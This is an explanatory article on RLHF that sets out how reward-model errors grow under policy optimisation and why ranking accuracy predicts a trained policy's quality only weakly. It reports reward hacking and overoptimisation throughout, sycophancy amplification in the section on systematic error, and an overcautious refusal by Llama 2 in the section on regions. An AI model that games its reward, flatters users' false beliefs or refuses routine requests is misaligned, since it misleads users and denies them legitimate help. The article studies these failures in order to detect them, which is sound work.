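# Evaluating a trained policy rather than its reward model

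## Reward models, policies and the two things one can test

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on example answers that people have written. The resulting model follows instructions, but it can still be unhelpful, misleading or unsafe, and many requests have no single right answer to imitate. Developers therefore add a stage based on human judgements. People pick the better of two answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict those picks, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

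The language model in training is called the *policy*, which in reinforcement learning means a probability distribution π(*y*|*x*) over possible responses *y* for each prompt *x*. A user who sends a prompt sees one response drawn from that distribution. The *starting policy* is the policy before this last stage of training. The model that scores responses is the *reward model*, and the score that training maximises is the *proxy reward*. It is a proxy because developers want good responses, and nobody knows how to write "good" as a formula.

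### From comparisons to a score

In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert gives the standard reason for asking people to compare answers rather than write ideal ones or give marks, which is that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Someone asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions change. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

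The record of that choice contains only which answer was chosen. It may have been chosen because it was correct, because it was longer, or because the caveat sounded responsible. A reward model trained on many such records has to infer the reason.

To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of response *y* to prompt *x*, the probability that a person prefers response *a* to response *b* is

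$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The gap is 1, and the formula predicts that people will prefer the Ramaphosa answer about 73% of the time. A gap of 3 would give 95%, and a gap of zero 50%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the actual choice. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked Ramaphosa and 1.31 if they picked Zuma. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number.

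The formula depends only on the gap between two scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 predict the same 73% as any other pair one point apart. A score of 1.5 therefore means nothing by itself, and a given rise in the average score during training doesn't correspond to a fixed improvement in quality. The formula also assumes that a single scale can represent everyone's preferences. Lambert points out that this scale has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, plus whatever the labelling interface nudged people towards.

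### Ways of optimising against the score

With a reward model in hand, developers look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

The left term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The right term is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the policy's response distribution has moved from the starting policy's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that moves too far may raise its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

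This objective has an exact solution. Under the best policy, each response's probability is its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\tau}$, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. If τ is 0.5 and two responses start out equally likely, the one that scores a point higher ends up about 7.4 times as likely as the other. There are too many possible responses to compute this solution directly for a language model, so practical methods approximate it in different ways.

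*Policy-gradient training* is the classic way to train a policy with a reward model. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the best-known algorithm of this kind for language models, limits the size of each update.

In *best-of-n sampling*, the model generates *n* responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. This doesn't change the model's weights, but it shifts the responses users see towards higher scores, and a larger *n* shifts them further.

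*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, does not use a separate reward model. In the exact solution, the best policy is the starting policy reweighted by reward, so how much more likely a response has become since the start of training can serve as the reward. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that developers can minimise directly on the recorded comparisons. In basic DPO, the policy writes no new responses until training is over.

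*Rubric-based rewards* take the score from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, each of which a judge marks as met or not met. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt. In one version, the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. With one criterion of each sort, a response that misses only the important one gets a reward of 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. In another version, which did better overall, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single rating.

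The judge in their experiments was a language model, but some criteria don't need one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a design in which code checks whatever it can match exactly, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer, and a model marks the rest. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics are attractive because they extend reinforcement learning to tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. A rubric replaces the reward model but doesn't change the optimiser. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, trained by policy gradient on 16 fresh responses per prompt from the current policy. A judge that uses a rubric also makes mistakes, and its score is still a proxy reward.

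### Ranking accuracy and win rate

One can test whether the reward model ranks a fixed set of responses correctly, or whether the responses that the policy now produces are good. An answer to one question is easily mistaken for an answer to the other.

The measure for the ranking question is *ranking accuracy*, the share of test comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a good current example of a benchmark for this, with 1,865 prompts and responses from human writers or from one of 20 models. Most prompts have one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model passes if it scores the right one highest. Guessing would pass 25% of the time on these prompts and 50% of the time on a test made of pairs, so percentages from the two kinds of test are not directly comparable.

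All of those responses existed before anyone trained a policy against the reward model under test. The same responses serve for every reward model, so the benchmark is repeatable and takes little compute, but it can miss behaviour that a policy develops during training. Suppose a team fixes its test set in January and trains its policy in March, and during training the policy starts ending medical answers with a confident, invented statistic. If no response in the January set does this, ranking accuracy cannot show whether the reward model scores it highly. Liu and colleagues explain in statistical terms that good prediction on the distribution the reward model learned from does not guarantee good behaviour on the distribution the optimised policy creates. The shift between the two is not random, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including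 responses it scores highly by mistake.

The usual measure for the policy question is *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one policy's response to another's. Typically, the trained policy and the starting policy each generate new responses to the same prompts, and a *reference judge* (a person, model, panel or check that plays no part in training) picks between them. Because training changes the responses a policy is likely to generate, each new policy has to be tested again, with the cost of new judgments each time.

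One can collect the policy's new responses, have people compare them, and measure how accurately the reward model ranks them. This is useful, but it still measures the reward model, not the policy. A reward model may consistently rank bad responses above worse ones while the policy gives users only bad responses. It may also be very inaccurate on legal questions yet do no visible harm if the policy's legal answers barely change in training. Benchmark accuracy is still worth having, and Malik and colleagues call it a prerequisite for strong RLHF training, though not a sufficient one.

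### Regions

Win rate also has a weakness, because it is an average and can hide poor results on some kinds of prompts. A trained policy that wins on 260 of 400 general prompts but only 30 of 100 medical ones has an overall win rate of 58%, which looks like a clear improvement. Detecting the poor medical results requires dividing what the policy does into *regions*, where a region is a describable set of prompts, responses or both.

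The simplest regions consist of prompts. Malik and colleagues score reward models separately on prompts that carry a precise constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u". The top reward model in their table averages 84.1% over the benchmark's six parts but scores only 66.3% on this one. A policy trained against it might well get worse at following exact instructions while improving elsewhere, and one would have to test the policy to find out.

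Other regions consist of responses that share a feature, whatever the prompt, such as long answers or answers full of headings and bullet points. Gunjal and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, say that reward models trained on preferences tend to overfit to these surface properties. Sorting prompts by topic will not reveal this kind of failure, because it is spread thinly across every topic.

Other regions can be described only by a prompt and a response together. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) mentions a well-known case in which Llama 2, Meta's chat model, refused to answer "How do I kill a Linux process", a routine question about stopping a computer program. The problem is the combination of a harmless request that contains an alarming word and a response that declines it. Neither the prompt nor refusal in general is at fault, since some requests should be refused.

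A policy has a *regional failure* when it gets worse in some region, or produces bad responses there more often, while its average score stays the same or rises. The medical prompts above would be an example.

### The objective-mismatch argument

Lambert and Calandra gave an early statement of the general problem. They called it *objective mismatch*, a term from an older branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. Developers train that model to predict what happens next and hope that better prediction will lead to better control. Control may not improve, because the model can get better on average while getting worse in the few situations that matter for the task. Similarly, in RLHF, developers train the reward model to predict preferences and hope that better prediction will lead to a better policy.

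They argue that the problem is harder in RLHF because the reward model, the policy and the evaluations used to judge the policy are measured separately, and their scores need not move together. Engineers commonly treat rising reward as proof that the policy is improving, and they assume that a reward model which predicts preferences is also a suitable thing to maximise. The evaluations that might catch the error cover only part of what users do. An agent planning in a simulated world eventually gets a true reward from its environment, but RLHF has no such environment. In his lecture, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

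The argument seems right as a warning about what one can infer, and it does not depend on any particular algorithm. DPO ties the reward and the policy together, but Lambert and Calandra note that the problems of choosing preference data and evaluating the result remain. The argument is weaker as an account of what went wrong in particular models, because *The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper and reports no experiments. The symptoms it describes (wordy answers, hedging, needless refusals) are consistent with a mismatch between reward model and policy, but they would also be consistent with a reward model that accurately learned the preferences of labellers who liked wordy and cautious answers. The paper does not claim that RLHF fails overall, and it grants that the existing objective works well enough to deserve heavy investment.

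Lambert and Calandra place much of their hope in better reward models and better ways of evaluating them, and *RewardBench 2*, which Lambert co-wrote, is part of that effort. But they also note that signs of the mismatch are easiest to see in the link between policy training and evaluation, even though they think this link contributes least to it. That is a good reason to test the policy itself, whatever one thinks of the reward model.

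Evaluators first need to understand how optimisation turns a small region of error into a common behaviour, which determines what to look for, and how much a reward model's accuracy can predict about the policy, which determines how much testing is left to do. They should choose the judges and prompts before training, when nobody has a result to defend. During training, they measure *drift*, meaning any change in the policy's responses relative to the starting policy, at successive checkpoints (saved copies of the policy). They then search for regions that got worse and trace each failure to a cause, which may lie in the reward model, the preference data, the optimiser or the judge. They can say what the testing has established about the policy only after completing these steps.

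## How a small region of error grows under optimisation

A reward model can greatly overrate one kind of response without doing harm, as long as the policy rarely writes it. Training tends to make overrated responses more common, so a mistake that hardly affected the average score at the start can dominate it by the end. We can calculate the size of this effect exactly for the ideal KL-penalised policy of the previous section.

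### The reweighting identity

Let *e* be the error in a response's score, meaning its proxy reward minus its true reward (the score that a perfect measure of quality would give it). A positive *e* means that the score is too high. Let *w* be the response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting policy, so a response with *w* = 5 has become five times as likely. The average error over what the trained policy writes is

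$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] = \sum_y \pi_{\text{start}}(y|x)\, w(y)\, e(y) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[w\,e]$$

In words, one takes the starting policy's responses and counts each of them *w* times. The trained policy's probabilities must sum to one, so *w* averages 1 over the starting policy, and the same identity can take the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[e] + \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{start}}(w, e)$$

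The average error grows if the responses that gained probability tend to have inflated scores. Optimisation makes this more likely because it raises *w* where the proxy reward is high, and a proxy reward can be high either because the response is good or because the error is large.

The identity holds for any training method, since it involves only the probabilities before and after. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same reasoning to study how often a policy agrees with a user's false belief. If one sorts responses into two groups, say those that agree and those that correct the user, the ideal KL-penalised policy changes the first group's share by

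$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here *p* is the group's starting share, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of exp(proxy/τ) inside and outside the group, and *Z* is the average over all responses. τ is the strength of the KL penalty, so a smaller τ means stronger optimisation. Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of τ. The group's share grows whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

### A region that starts at 2%

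Suppose that 2% of the starting policy's responses to a prompt fall in region B, which might be the answers that contain an invented statistic. Their true reward is −1, but the reward model gives them +2. All other responses have a true reward of 0, and the reward model also gives them 0. The error is 3 inside B and 0 elsewhere, so it averages only 0.06 over the starting policy's responses.

The KL-penalised optimum multiplies each response's probability by exp(proxy/τ), then rescales the results to sum to 1. With τ at 0.5, the multiplier for B is exp(4), or about 54.6. B's probability of 0.02 becomes a weight of 1.09, while the rest stays at 0.98. Dividing by the total of 2.07 gives B a share of 53%. The same calculation at other penalties gives this table.

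| τ | B's share | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Average error | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.26 | −0.13 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 1.05 | −0.53 | 1.58 | 1.38 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 1.97 | −0.98 | 2.95 | 3.77 |

The reward model is the same in every row. Its average error at τ = 0.5 is 26 times what it was before training because B is 26 times as common. The average proxy reward, which is the number engineers can watch, improves with each row.

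Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar effect. If responses in B always outscore the others, the user gets one whenever any of the *n* samples falls in B. The probability of this is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or 28% for best-of-16 and 73% for best-of-64. If no two responses tie, the KL divergence of best-of-*n* is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.8 nats for *n* = 16 and 3.2 for *n* = 64. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula in its experiments.

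Best-of-*n* depends only on the order of the scores, so B's share would be the same if its score were 200 instead of 2. Under a KL penalty, B's share also depends on the size of the gap between scores. Raising B's score from 2 to 4 at τ = 1 increases its share from 13% to 53%, the same effect as halving τ.

### A bound on the average error

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. Applied to *w* and *e*, it gives

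$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[e^2]}\;\sqrt{1 + \chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[(w-1)^2]$$

The left factor is the root-mean-square error on the starting policy's responses. χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which, like KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved. In the example, the root-mean-square error is √(0.02 × 9), or 0.42. At τ = 0.5, 1 + χ² is about 14.1, so the bound is 1.59, and the actual average error is 1.58.

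The bound is this close because the policy has moved nearly all of its extra probability to the responses with the error, but it is usually looser. An error of 0.06 on every response has the same starting average as the error in the example, but it stays at 0.06 however much the policy is optimised, because adding a constant to all scores does not affect training. The danger comes from error concentrated in a few responses, and an average taken before training does not show whether the error is concentrated or uniform.

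### Why ranking accuracy misses the region

If two responses are drawn at random from the starting policy, the chance that exactly one comes from B is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.9%. A reward model that gets every such pair wrong therefore loses less than four percentage points of ranking accuracy. If it would otherwise rank 80% of all pairs correctly, it drops to about 77%, and nobody could tell from that figure that it misranks every pair of this kind.

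The example has so far ignored differences in proxy reward within a region. This keeps the arithmetic short, but it means that the policy can raise its proxy reward only by changing B's share, and that the reward model can rank only pairs with one response in B and one outside it. Suppose instead that half of the responses outside B are good (true reward +1) and half are poor (true reward −1), that the reward model scores all of these correctly, and that B is unchanged. The reward model now correctly ranks 96% of the pairs in which one response is truly better, and the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.91 over the starting policy's responses.

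At τ = 1, the average true reward rises from −0.02 to 0.60, because the policy writes far more good responses. B's share also rises, from 2% to 9%. This is a regional failure, as defined in the previous section, and an overall win rate would probably show a clear improvement. At τ = 0.5, B's share reaches 23% and the average true reward falls to 0.52, while the average proxy reward rises from 0.87 to 1.20. At τ = 0.25, B's share is 69% and the average true reward is −0.38, well below the starting policy's. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls, and in this version it begins at a τ of about 0.75. The regional failure appears earlier, while the average true reward is still rising.

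The spread of scores within B matters too. Suppose 99% of B's responses score −1 and 1% score +4, while everything outside B scores 0 again. B's average score is then −0.95, which looks safe. At τ = 1 its share falls slightly, to 1.8%, but at τ = 0.5 it jumps to 38%, nearly all of it from the few responses that score +4. This happens because, as Shapira and colleagues point out, exponential averages depend more on the highest scores as optimisation gets stronger. A region can therefore look harmless after a short or cautious training run but become common after a stronger one.

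### When the proxy correlates with the truth

One might hope that a high correlation between proxy and true reward rules this out. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, work out what such a correlation does guarantee. They start from the idea that people choose a proxy because it tracks the goal on ordinary behaviour, which here means the starting policy's responses. If ρ is the correlation on those responses and σ denotes a standard deviation over them, then

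$$\frac{\text{gain in true reward}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The proof again uses Cauchy-Schwarz, this time on the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain. The resulting lower bound on true reward rises with the policy's gain in proxy reward and falls with the distance the policy has moved. It falls less per unit of distance when the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is higher.

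In the version of the example with good and poor responses, σ for the true reward is almost exactly 1, so the results are effectively in points of reward. With a correlation of 0.91, the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.51 at τ = 1, where the actual gain is 0.62, and at least 0.50 at τ = 0.5, where the actual gain is 0.54. The same correlation no longer guarantees a gain at τ = 0.25, where the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.37 and the actual loss is 0.36.

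Using the theorem in practice requires an estimate of ρ that includes the rare responses that cause the trouble. A sample of 100 responses would contain about two from B. There may also be no policy for which the theorem guarantees an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both rewards, yet the lower bound is never above zero.

They also tested the idea on a language model, with a large reward model standing in for the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting policy's true reward was 16.37. Training with no penalty cut it to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. This is good evidence that some limit on how far the policy moves is necessary, but weaker evidence for chi-squared over KL, because the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the spread of 0.27 between training runs under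 the KL penalty. The larger reward model was also an imperfect stand-in. They did not train a policy on it directly because they had found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

There is still a good theoretical reason to consider chi-squared, which penalises concentrating probability on a few rare responses much more heavily than KL does. When a response becomes 26 times as likely, as those in B did at τ = 0.5, the KL penalty on it grows with the logarithm of 26, about 3.3, whereas the chi-squared penalty grows with 26 itself. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) goes further by training the policy to maximise a pessimistic lower bound on the true improvement, again built from the correlation and the chi-squared divergence.

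### Random error

The explanation so far assumes that B's score is inflated. Such errors can have several causes, and the effects of optimisation and extra data depend on the cause.

The most familiar kind of error is random. Suppose that each proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise. The responses with the highest scores will tend to have both high true rewards and positive noise, so their true rewards will fall short of their scores. This is the *regressional Goodhart effect*, named after regression to the mean and Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

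Wen and colleagues analyse the case in which true reward and noise both follow normal distributions. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average,

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

points of true reward. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, half of any gain is real, and the reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. If the noise has half the standard deviation, 80% of the gain is real and ranking accuracy is about 85%. In either case true reward keeps rising with the proxy, only more slowly. If all reward error were like this, ranking accuracy would be an excellent guide to what optimisation will do. When Wen and colleagues compared this prediction with actual reward models, they found outliers that noise of this sort could not explain.

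Even independent noise can be dangerous if very large errors are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the outcome depends on the tails of the error distribution. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose one response in a million has a spurious score of 1,000. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time gains about 10 points of average proxy reward with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats from the starting policy, while its true reward hardly changes. With heavy-tailed error, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the probability of a score instead fell exponentially, so that a score of 1,000 had a starting probability of about exp(−1,000), the same gain would require about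 10 nats.

The result is much better when the error is light-tailed and independent of true reward. If true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty then raises it without limit. The evidence from real reward models is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token strings with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 strings generated by a chat model with the larger of the two. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that gave the best of these 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. However, they could not search every possible string, and both reward models were small (1.4 and 7 billion parameters).

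Independence is the less realistic assumption. Earlier experiments had found that hard optimisation against small reward models makes true quality fall. Independent, light-tailed error would not cause this, and Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that error and quality are related. In their example, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre responses have any error. Under strong enough selection, the highest scores go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, and true quality stops improving. A reward model therefore has to be right on average at each level of quality, and the spread of its errors has to be similar across levels.

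### Systematic error in a region

In the two-region example, the reward model makes the same mistake on every response in B. Such an error can come from the preferences themselves, in which case collecting more comparisons of the same kind will not remove it.

Sycophancy is a good example. If labellers tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, a reward model that learns their preferences accurately will overrate agreement. Shapira and colleagues show this for an idealised reward model with unlimited data, so the cause cannot be noise or too few comparisons. The bias need not favour either side of a debate. Labellers might prefer answers that agree with the user whichever side the user takes, and the reward model would then learn to score agreement highly.

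To see how common this is, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to questions with known answers. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing responses got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then ran best-of-*n* sampling on responses that a policy had written without being told to endorse or correct the mistake. As *n* increased, the policy endorsed the mistake more often on the prompts where the reward models had favoured endorsement, and less often on the others.

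This is a fairly direct test of the mechanism, because the gap in scores predicted which way behaviour would move. The experiment put a mistaken belief into every prompt and used responses written for the purpose, so it does not show that 30–40% of real prompts are at risk. A policy trained with PPO also became more sycophantic overall than its starting policy, although the reward models scored corrections higher on most prompts. This is consistent with the formula, because a minority of prompts with large gaps can outweigh a majority with small ones.

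### Error where there were no training data

A reward model also has to score responses unlike anything in its training data. Wen and colleagues draw on a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, in which the *extremal Goodhart effect* occurs when optimisation reaches extreme cases where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a traffic simulator, where average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. A policy that maximised average speed learned to park cars on the motorway's on-ramps, so the traffic already on the motorway moved freely while everyone behind the parked cars waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation between speed and journey time in ordinary driving did not reveal the problem.

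For a reward model, thin coverage of a region means that few pairs compare responses inside it with responses outside it. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, and Shapira and colleagues note that only pairs with one response from each group can shift one group's scores relative to the other's. B's score relative to everything else therefore depends on the 3.9% of pairs that cross the boundary. Because these pairs are so rare, the error has little effect on ranking accuracy.

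In 10,000 random comparisons, about 390 pair a response in B with one outside it. If each region had a single score and people chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, those pairs would be enough to estimate the gap between B and the rest with a standard error of about 0.11. If B were ten times rarer, there would be about 40 such pairs and the standard error would be 0.36. If it were a hundred times rarer, there would be about four, and the standard error would be above 1, as large as the true gap. With no such pairs, adding 3 or 300 to every score in B would not change how well the reward model fits the data. The reward model would still score B's responses, but based on their resemblance to responses in the data. If confident answers containing statistics usually won their comparisons, a confident answer with an invented statistic would probably score well.

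These figures also suggest that noise is unlikely to cause an error as large as 3 in a region that holds 2% of responses. With 390 crossing pairs, the comparisons would have to be systematically wrong. In a region a hundred times rarer, chance and resemblance could easily produce an error that large.

Experiments confirm that reward models become less accurate on data unlike their training data, although the measured drops are modest. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary reward models with DPO's implicit reward (a response's gain in probability during training). Some tests changed the prompts, for example from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news articles. Others kept the prompts but took responses from a different language model. Both kinds of reward lost accuracy. They were about equally accurate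 on familiar data, where the ordinary reward model was ahead in 52% of comparisons, but on unfamiliar data it was ahead in 95%. DPO's implicit reward trailed by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most.

The difference carried over to training. Lin and colleagues started from one DPO-trained policy, which won 10.1% of comparisons against GPT-4 after a correction for length. They continued training it on new responses, ranked by either the separate reward model or the implicit reward. After two rounds, the policy trained with the separate reward model won 13.9% of comparisons, and the one trained with the implicit reward won 11.1%.

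None of these tests used responses from a policy trained to exploit the reward being tested, so a drop of a few points probably understates how much worse the same reward will do under optimisation.

### When errors do not grow

Many errors never become common. One reason is that a response's score can be too high and still be lower than the scores of other responses. Suppose B's true reward were −5 and the reward model gave it −1. The error would be 4, larger than in the original example, but B would still score below everything else, and at τ = 0.5 its share would fall from 2% to 0.3%. A region's growth depends on how its proxy reward compares with the proxy reward elsewhere, not on the size of the error. Likewise, a region of excellent responses will shrink if their scores are too low, and the average error over the trained policy's responses won't reveal the loss because the policy no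 longer produces them. An error can therefore be harmful, harmless or even helpful, depending on how it changes the policy.

Another reason is that the region may be out of reach. Reweighting multiplies probabilities, so a response with zero starting probability stays at zero. For a region with starting share *p* to make up more than half of all responses, its score must exceed that of the rest by more than τ ln((1 − *p*)/*p*). At τ = 0.5, that is just under 2 points for a region that starts at 2%, and 6.9 points for one that starts at one in a million. Practical training can also reinforce only the responses that the policy samples. With 16 samples per prompt, a one-in-a-million response turns up about once in 62,500 prompts. However, each update changes what the policy samples next, so a region that was out of reach at the start may come within reach later.

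A tight limit on KL divergence also keeps errors small. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are light-tailed, the change in their average goes to zero as the KL divergence does. But the limit has to be very tight to protect against a region like B. Under a limit of 0.1 nats, a policy could raise B from 2% to about 11%, and under a limit of 0.01 nats it could still double B. Teams also usually report KL as an average over prompts. An average of 0.14 nats could mean that the policy has moved 1.4 nats on a tenth of the prompts and not at all on the others, and B could make up more than half of the responses to that tenth.

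## What a reward model's score predicts about the policy

The only sure way to find out what policy a reward model will produce is to train a policy with it, which takes a lot of compute. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four starting policies with each of 13 reward models, running each combination three times, for 156 training runs in total. Measuring the ranking accuracy of the same 13 models required 500 prompts and no training.

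Testing the reward model costs less than testing a trained policy, and it also helps identify the source of a failure. When a trained policy turns out badly, the reward model may be at fault or the optimisation may have gone wrong, and Wen and colleagues point out that the policy's results alone cannot separate the two. A ranking test avoids this problem because it involves no optimiser. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls accuracy the more direct measure of whether a model has learned people's preferences, but adds that a good policy often doesn't need a perfectly accurate reward model. Several groups have now trained policies on a range of reward models to find out how far the reward model's score can substitute for testing the policy.

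### Three experiments from October 2024

Wen and colleagues built ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and degraded them to different degrees by flipping some of the labels in their training data. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and used the other nine as proxies. For each of the 90 pairs, they trained one policy against the proxy and another, with identical settings, against the true reward. They then divided the first policy's gain in true reward by the second's. A ratio of 1 means that training against the proxy raised the true reward as much as training against the true reward itself, and a negative ratio means that training against the proxy made the policy worse.

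They compared this ratio with accuracy on the first version of RewardBench. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.75 under best-of-*n* sampling and 0.61 under PPO. They call this a weak positive relationship, and reward models of similar accuracy did produce quite different policies. They also checked where the policy trained on the most accurate proxy placed among the nine, scoring first place 1, second place 1/2, third place 1/3 and so on. The average under PPO was 0.52, compared with 0.31 for picking a proxy at random.

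The design probably makes accuracy look like a better predictor of the policy's quality than it is. All ten reward models shared a base model and a dataset, and differed only in how many labels were flipped. If the dataset favoured long answers, the stand-in for the truth would favour them too, so this bias would not count as an error. The experiment therefore mostly lacks systematic errors like those that filled region B in the previous section's example.

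Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that the best policies came from reward models of middling accuracy, whether the reward was for relevance, factuality or completeness. They trained T5 models, an older and smaller family of language models, to answer factual questions. They saved reward models at different points in training, which gave them accuracies from about chance level up to 77%. They then trained the policies with PPO and stopped a run if its KL divergence passed a threshold.

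There are good reasons to doubt this paradox. Chen and colleagues scored the finished policies with three more reward models, whose accuracies were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%. The most accurate reward models under test reached 69%, 77% and 70% on the same three tasks, so the scoring models were barely more accurate. Chen and colleagues also picked the best policy from many combinations of reward model and training length, and the top result among many is partly luck. They attribute the result to overfitting but did not test that explanation separately. The experiment is decent evidence that the last few points of accuracy may not improve the policy, but it only weakly supports the claim that they make it worse.

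The third experiment is the only one of the three in which people judged the policies. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used nine reward models to tune Llama-3.1-8B by DPO. They put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes. Of the 12 reward-model metrics they compared, plain accuracy best predicted how the policies did. This is the most favourable result for accuracy in the literature. However, among the top reward models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena results, so how well accuracy predicts the policy depends a good deal on the data used to measure it.

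### Why the results differ

The answer depends partly on the training method. Best-of-*n*, like ranking accuracy, depends only on the order of the scores. DPO uses the reward model only to pick the better response in each pair. The reward model labels a fixed set of responses and never scores what the policy writes later, which *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) identifies as a limitation of Frick's experiment. PPO uses the size of each score and keeps using the reward model to score new responses. Ranking accuracy should therefore predict best-of-*n* and DPO results fairly well and PPO results less well.

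This is consistent with Wen's correlation, which fell from 0.75 with best-of-*n* to 0.61 with PPO, and with Frick's good result, which came from DPO. According to Lai and colleagues, Malik and colleagues similarly found that RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with best-of-*n* performance but often failed to predict how the policy performed after RLHF.

Stronger optimisation also changes which comparisons are informative. Wen and colleagues sorted responses by true reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. The most predictive tests compared middling responses with poor ones for best-of-*n*, and the best responses with middling ones for PPO. PPO had moved the policy further, so its responses ranked higher and the reward model's mistakes about mediocre answers no longer mattered much.

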